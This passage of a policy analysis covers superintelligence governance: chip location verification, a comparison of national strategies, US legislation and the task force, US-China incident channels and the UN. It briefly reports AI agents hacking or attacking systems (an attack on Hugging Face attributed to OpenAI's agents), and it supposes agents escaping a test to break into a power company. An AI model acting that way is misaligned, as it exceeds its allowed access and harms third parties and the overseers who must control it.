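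Chips could also report their location by exchanging signals with known landmarks. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 km away. This is accurate enough to show which country most chips are in. Other features could make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a digital permit, or limit the number of chips it could connect to. Under such a limit, a company could use its chips to answer customers' questions but not to train a new frontier model. Updating the chips' existing software could provide some of these features.

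Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that this would be perfectly secure. It may be enough against smugglers, but a treaty would have to work against governments, whose best engineers could take the chips apart in secret. Patell and Guest discuss stronger protection built into the hardware and cite an estimate that it might take several years to develop.

An inspector would need to establish that the AI systems a country has declared are within the agreed limits, and that it has no undeclared ones. Checking the declared systems is difficult because tests may miss some abilities and the developer will want to protect its secrets. As for undeclared systems, Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily find hidden data centres. Patell and Guest are less confident, and expect that inspectors would have to track large amounts of computing power throughout the country. The disagreement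 is partly about scale, since a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, but a smaller one might look like an ordinary warehouse.

Better software makes this problem harder every year. Suppose a secret site has one twentieth of the chips needed to train a forbidden model. If better software halves the number required every six months, the site will have enough in about 26 months. A treaty would therefore have to lower its limits regularly or restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to monitor. A general halt would probably slow such research, so the treaty might last longer than this calculation suggests.

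Imperfect verification can still be useful. If a secret project would need three years to succeed and inspectors have a 50% chance of finding it each year, it would escape only about one time in eight. Other countries would also have time to respond. But if the last steps to superintelligence took only three months, yearly inspections would offer little protection. Verification is therefore most useful if countries stop well short of superintelligence.

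### What each strategy takes for granted

Governments can combine some of these strategies but not all of them. Better verification would help with a ban, reassurance and the later stages of MAIM, so it is a sensible investment for a government that hasn't chosen among them. Extreme secrecy would support primacy but make the other three harder. The entries below simplify each position.

| Strategy | Speed of progress | First-mover advantage | Control of superintelligence | Verification |
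|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primacy | Very fast, so months matter | Decisive | Possible with enough lead time | Mostly after victory |
| MAIM | Fast, but slow enough for rivals to react | Decisive unless rivals intervene | Unlikely if AI research runs at full speed without people | Spying first, inspections later |
| AGI Rideout | Uncertain and uneven | Possible but not inevitable | Left mainly to other policies | Not essential |
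| Resilient Equilibrium | Gradual and uneven | Limited | Failures likely, but society can absorb them | Helpful, with good intelligence |
| Freedom of Action | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Worth developing now |
| Demonstrating restraint | Fast enough to alarm rivals | Possibly decisive, and feared in any case | Good enough for the leader to keep its promises | Essential for the strongest promises |
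| Slowdown or ban | Dangerous, but governments can slow it | Not worth the shared risk | Not yet possible | Essential |

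## What governments and legislatures have said and done

Governments have said much more about superintelligence than they have written into law. The Trump administration relies on voluntary commitments from American AI developers and uses binding rules mainly to keep advanced chips away from China. Some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence outright, but their bill has not left committee.

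| Date | Action | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A US commission recommends a programme to acquire AGI | Advice to Congress |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Guidance for federal agencies |
| December 2025 | Congress orders the Pentagon to study AGI | Law, but it requires only a study |
| September 2026 | Members of Congress introduce a ban on superintelligence | Bill in committee |
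| September 2026 | The US and China agree on a channel for AI incidents | Political commitment |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary |
| November 2026 | The US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips | Binding rule |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree that people must take part in military decisions | Spoken understanding |

### The American case for going first

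The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the most explicit proposal for a race in November 2024. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI and asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its top priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. The commission can only advise, and Congress has not created the programme. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, responded that "an AGI race is a suicide race", according to the Common Dreams opinion article *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). The Genesis Mission also uses the Manhattan Project comparison, but its goal is faster research, not AGI.

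The AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 measures. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, said the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. Much of the plan aims to speed up permits for data centres, reduce regulation and promote exports of American AI. In the plan, the administration also told agencies to test frontier models for national security risks, support research on controlling AI, and make it harder to order dangerous synthetic DNA. It therefore recognised some of the risks, but sought to address them without slowing AI development.

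Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has given the fullest official argument for this position. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview published on 3 October 2026, that "the risk of not being first is high". Reuters' *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force* (2026) confirms the interview. According to an AFP report in Arab News, *White House AI task force will prevent ‘overregulation’*, he also said that coming second would increase known and unknown risks, "particularly from our adversaries", and that coming first would leave the United States better able to deal with them.

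Clayton used the word "superintelligence", but his government now uses that term for all AI, so the remark doesn't show that he expects artificial superintelligence. The remark also leaves out the risks that a frightened rival will attack whoever leads in AI, or that the leader will lose control of its own AI.

Three days before the Journal published the interview, Clayton rejected a pause on more advanced models. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes him telling CNBC that the United States had promoted aviation and aviation safety at the same time and would do the same with AI. The comparison doesn't fit current policy very well, because a new airliner needs a government certificate before it can carry passengers, whereas Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences for new AI models.

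### The White House accord and the "Super Intelligence Force"

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for AI risks. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance presented this as working with the industry instead of regulating it. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so the government could not fine a company for breaking it, for example by dismissing its auditor after an unwelcome report.

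Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" five days later, with Clayton in charge. Its vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the office that manages federal staff. Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The group has 120 days (until 1 February 2027, if counted from 4 October) to report to Trump on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role in overseeing it.

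Its charter, which the Journal obtained, requires the group to pursue two aims that may conflict, planning for AI-enabled threats to society and preventing "overregulation and regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that companies bend the rules to suit themselves. Hindustan Times reports that the charter also raises the question of whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards.

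The group first met on 15 October. It adopted the charter and asked the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks leads, to study three areas of risk. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), a partisan source, lists these as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* adds that the group formed committees on incident reporting, infrastructure protection, and law enforcement.

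Clayton soon sounded more willing to impose rules. On 30 September he had argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI. By 17 October he was saying that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and the task force was considering mandatory incident reports. Between those dates, the public learned of another failure, in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August (MeriTalk, 2026). Clayton said that a company whose product hacks a website is responsible for the hack, even if the AI acted on its own.

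A reporting duty would give the government information it now gets only if a company volunteers it or somebody else notices. But the task force can't create new laws. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that it has no lasting strategy backed by congressional authority, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer wonders whether it will produce real protections or only publicity.

### Congress: a study, a proposed ban and an election

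In Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must examine AI more advanced than any existing system, including AI that approaches AGI, and propose how the armed forces should adopt and oversee it. Its report is due on 31 January 2027. The law does not order the Pentagon to build AGI or limit what companies may build.

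The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, with Representative Yassamin Ansari among its original supporters.

The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House version, whose ban would cover AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields and AI that could destroy or disempower humanity. Both parts of the definition could include systems that fall short of ASI as policy papers usually describe it. For example, a model could help cause a catastrophe and still be worse than people at many kinds of work. Some reckless violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

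The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, could do that much computing in less than 12 days. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, was trained with about twice that much computing, so the pause would affect every leading American laboratory. Developers could not train or modify these systems, or release new ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. The bill gives no date for this, so hiring delays would prolong the pause.

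Some employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Critics say that slowing American developers would help their foreign competitors.

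The 3 November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. The next day, Ansari said a pause and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda on its first day in the majority, and Casar agreed. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay doubting that people could keep control of AI a thousand times smarter than they are. Ansari shared it and wrote that Congress had to act before 2027.

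She has little chance of getting the ban through. A count in WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) gives Democrats 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, with ten House races and one Senate race apparently undecided. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need about five Republicans even if they all voted together. Trump could then veto the bill, and The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026) reports that he reminded the new majority of his veto the day after the election. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes. Even if Democrats won every undecided seat, they would need at least 24 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

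Democrats also disagree among themselves. Senator Maria Cantwell will probably chair the committee that holds the Senate version of the ban, but her plan instead calls for enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* gives the best prospects to measures that both parties support, such as chip export controls and children's online safety.

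The majority will be able to call witnesses, demand documents and issue subpoenas without the president's approval. House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The request is not binding, but a company that refuses may have to explain why at a hearing in 2027.

It is harder to tell what voters want Congress to do about superintelligence. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* cites an NBC exit poll in which 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI and data centres, so the results don't separate people worried only about higher electricity bills from those afraid of losing control of AI.

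Some states already have binding rules. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Democratic control makes Congress less likely to override such laws.

### What China says it wants

Xi Jinping argues that countries should develop and share AI together. In July 2026 he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He offered to help developing countries build their own AI capabilities. The Daily Jagran (2026) reports that he later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa.

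Shared access would help poorer countries, but it would also serve China's interests. If factories in Brazil and Indonesia used free Chinese models, American companies would earn less from their lead and China would gain influence over technical standards. The speech therefore doesn't show whether China would share a superintelligence if it built one first.

China's plans for its economy focus on using AI. In August 2025 its cabinet published an "AI Plus" policy, which aimed for AI agents and devices to reach 70% adoption in key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Some Chinese companies have bolder goals. DeepSeek says it wants to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards superintelligence. The Chinese government does not necessarily share these ambitions, though it could later back or take over a promising project.

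China's behaviour in the chip market is also ambiguous. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence. Bessent says they have ordered few because China wants to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The small orders are some evidence against a crash programme, because a government that expected superintelligence within a year or two would probably want every chip it could get. But a government planning for a longer race might avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply.

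The Chinese armed forces have a more definite interest in AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that they want to use it to make decisions faster and act before an enemy does. This requires fast, reliable software for particular military tasks, not superintelligence. Liao's account is an outsider's reading of a secretive organisation. Foreigners can study Chinese speeches, military journals and purchases, but these reveal little about classified projects, and officials may be writing partly for foreign readers.

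### A channel for AI incidents

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the first two meetings produced agreements to communicate better about AI risks, create new bodies for trade and investment, and extend a trade truce until 10 January 2027. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, handled both the AI and trade talks.

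In September the US and Chinese leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and both governments put this in writing. In a November speech quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could give each country a better idea of what the other considers dangerous, but they would not let either verify what the other is building.

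The channel could help most when AI does something that looks like an attack. Suppose American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company. China might think the US government had ordered it, and an early warning from Washington could prevent retaliation. But Washington has to know about the incident before it can report it. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to link the attack to its own agents. During a similar delay, American officials could wrongly deny that American agents were responsible.

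In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would answer calls at each end. A stolen model, a hacked hospital and a stock-market crash might require calls to different officials. The channel would be more useful if each country legally required companies to report incidents to their government quickly.

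RAND has tested how American decision-makers might handle this kind of uncertainty in its "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants play the president's senior advisers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025) describes one exercise in which a wave of cyberattacks hits the United States and the players don't know at first who or what is behind it. They worked hard to find out, because their options depended on the answer. They could threaten or punish a state if it was responsible, but if an AI had escaped human control, punishing another state would be useless, and they might need that state's help to shut the system down.

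The exercise supports the case for an incident channel and for better ways to trace attacks. It is weaker evidence about what a real government would do, because RAND wrote the scenario, no participant stood to lose an election or a war, and a simulated rival can't recreate the distrust between Washington and Beijing.

### A spoken understanding on military decisions

On 16 November, before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, where they could previously rent computing power they were not allowed to buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The rule is enforceable, unlike the agreements on AI safety. It shows that the administration sees no contradiction between talking to China and trying to hold it back.

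Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). In his speech to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit the same day, Trump called AI "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements". He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not let anyone stifle the technology.

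Trump was somewhat open to rules that the United States and China agree on between themselves. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at the White House on 20 November, then added that "whoever wins SI wins".

Bessent gave a more specific account that day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He said this was separate from the competition between the two countries, in which the United States had to stay ahead. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. By contrast, News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*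 (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding goes further than the one President Biden reached with Xi in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is also much vaguer, because nobody has said publicly what counts as a "major" action or how much a person has to do. For example, both governments could claim human involvement if one officer had to approve each of 120 targets an hour proposed by an AI. The officer would have 30 seconds per target, which may be too little time to do anything but agree.

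Liao fears that commanders will come to depend on the machine's recommendations in wartime unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. The command need not conflict with the understanding if people still approve major operations, but outsiders can't tell which operations the Pentagon or the Chinese armed forces would require people to approve.

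A law could make the American side of the promise firmer. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability when the armed forces use AI, but neither has passed, and they would bind only the United States. Trump and Xi could put the understanding in writing when they next meet, which should be at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but that a treaty like those on nuclear arms control is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

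### The United Nations and the middle powers

On 23 September 2026, the day Sanders unveiled his bill, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes technology executives urging the UN to act. The council can pass resolutions that bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto them. Trump's speech in Shenzhen makes it hard to imagine his government accepting binding global limits on AI.

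Countries that don't control the leading laboratories need other ways to protect themselves. The European Union sets rules for companies that want access to its large market. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in the American bill. The Act doesn't ban superintelligence, and a company could avoid its requirements by keeping a dangerous model off the European market, for example by using it only for its own research.

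India worries more about access because it is one of the world's largest users of AI but has trouble getting advanced chips and the most powerful models. In March 2024, its government began a 10,372 crore rupee (roughly $1.2 billion) programme to expand computing capacity, data and training. It supports international cooperation on safety but prefers flexible rules that each country can adapt. A strict global limit on computing power might protect India from a dangerous race between the United States and China, but it could leave India permanently behind them.
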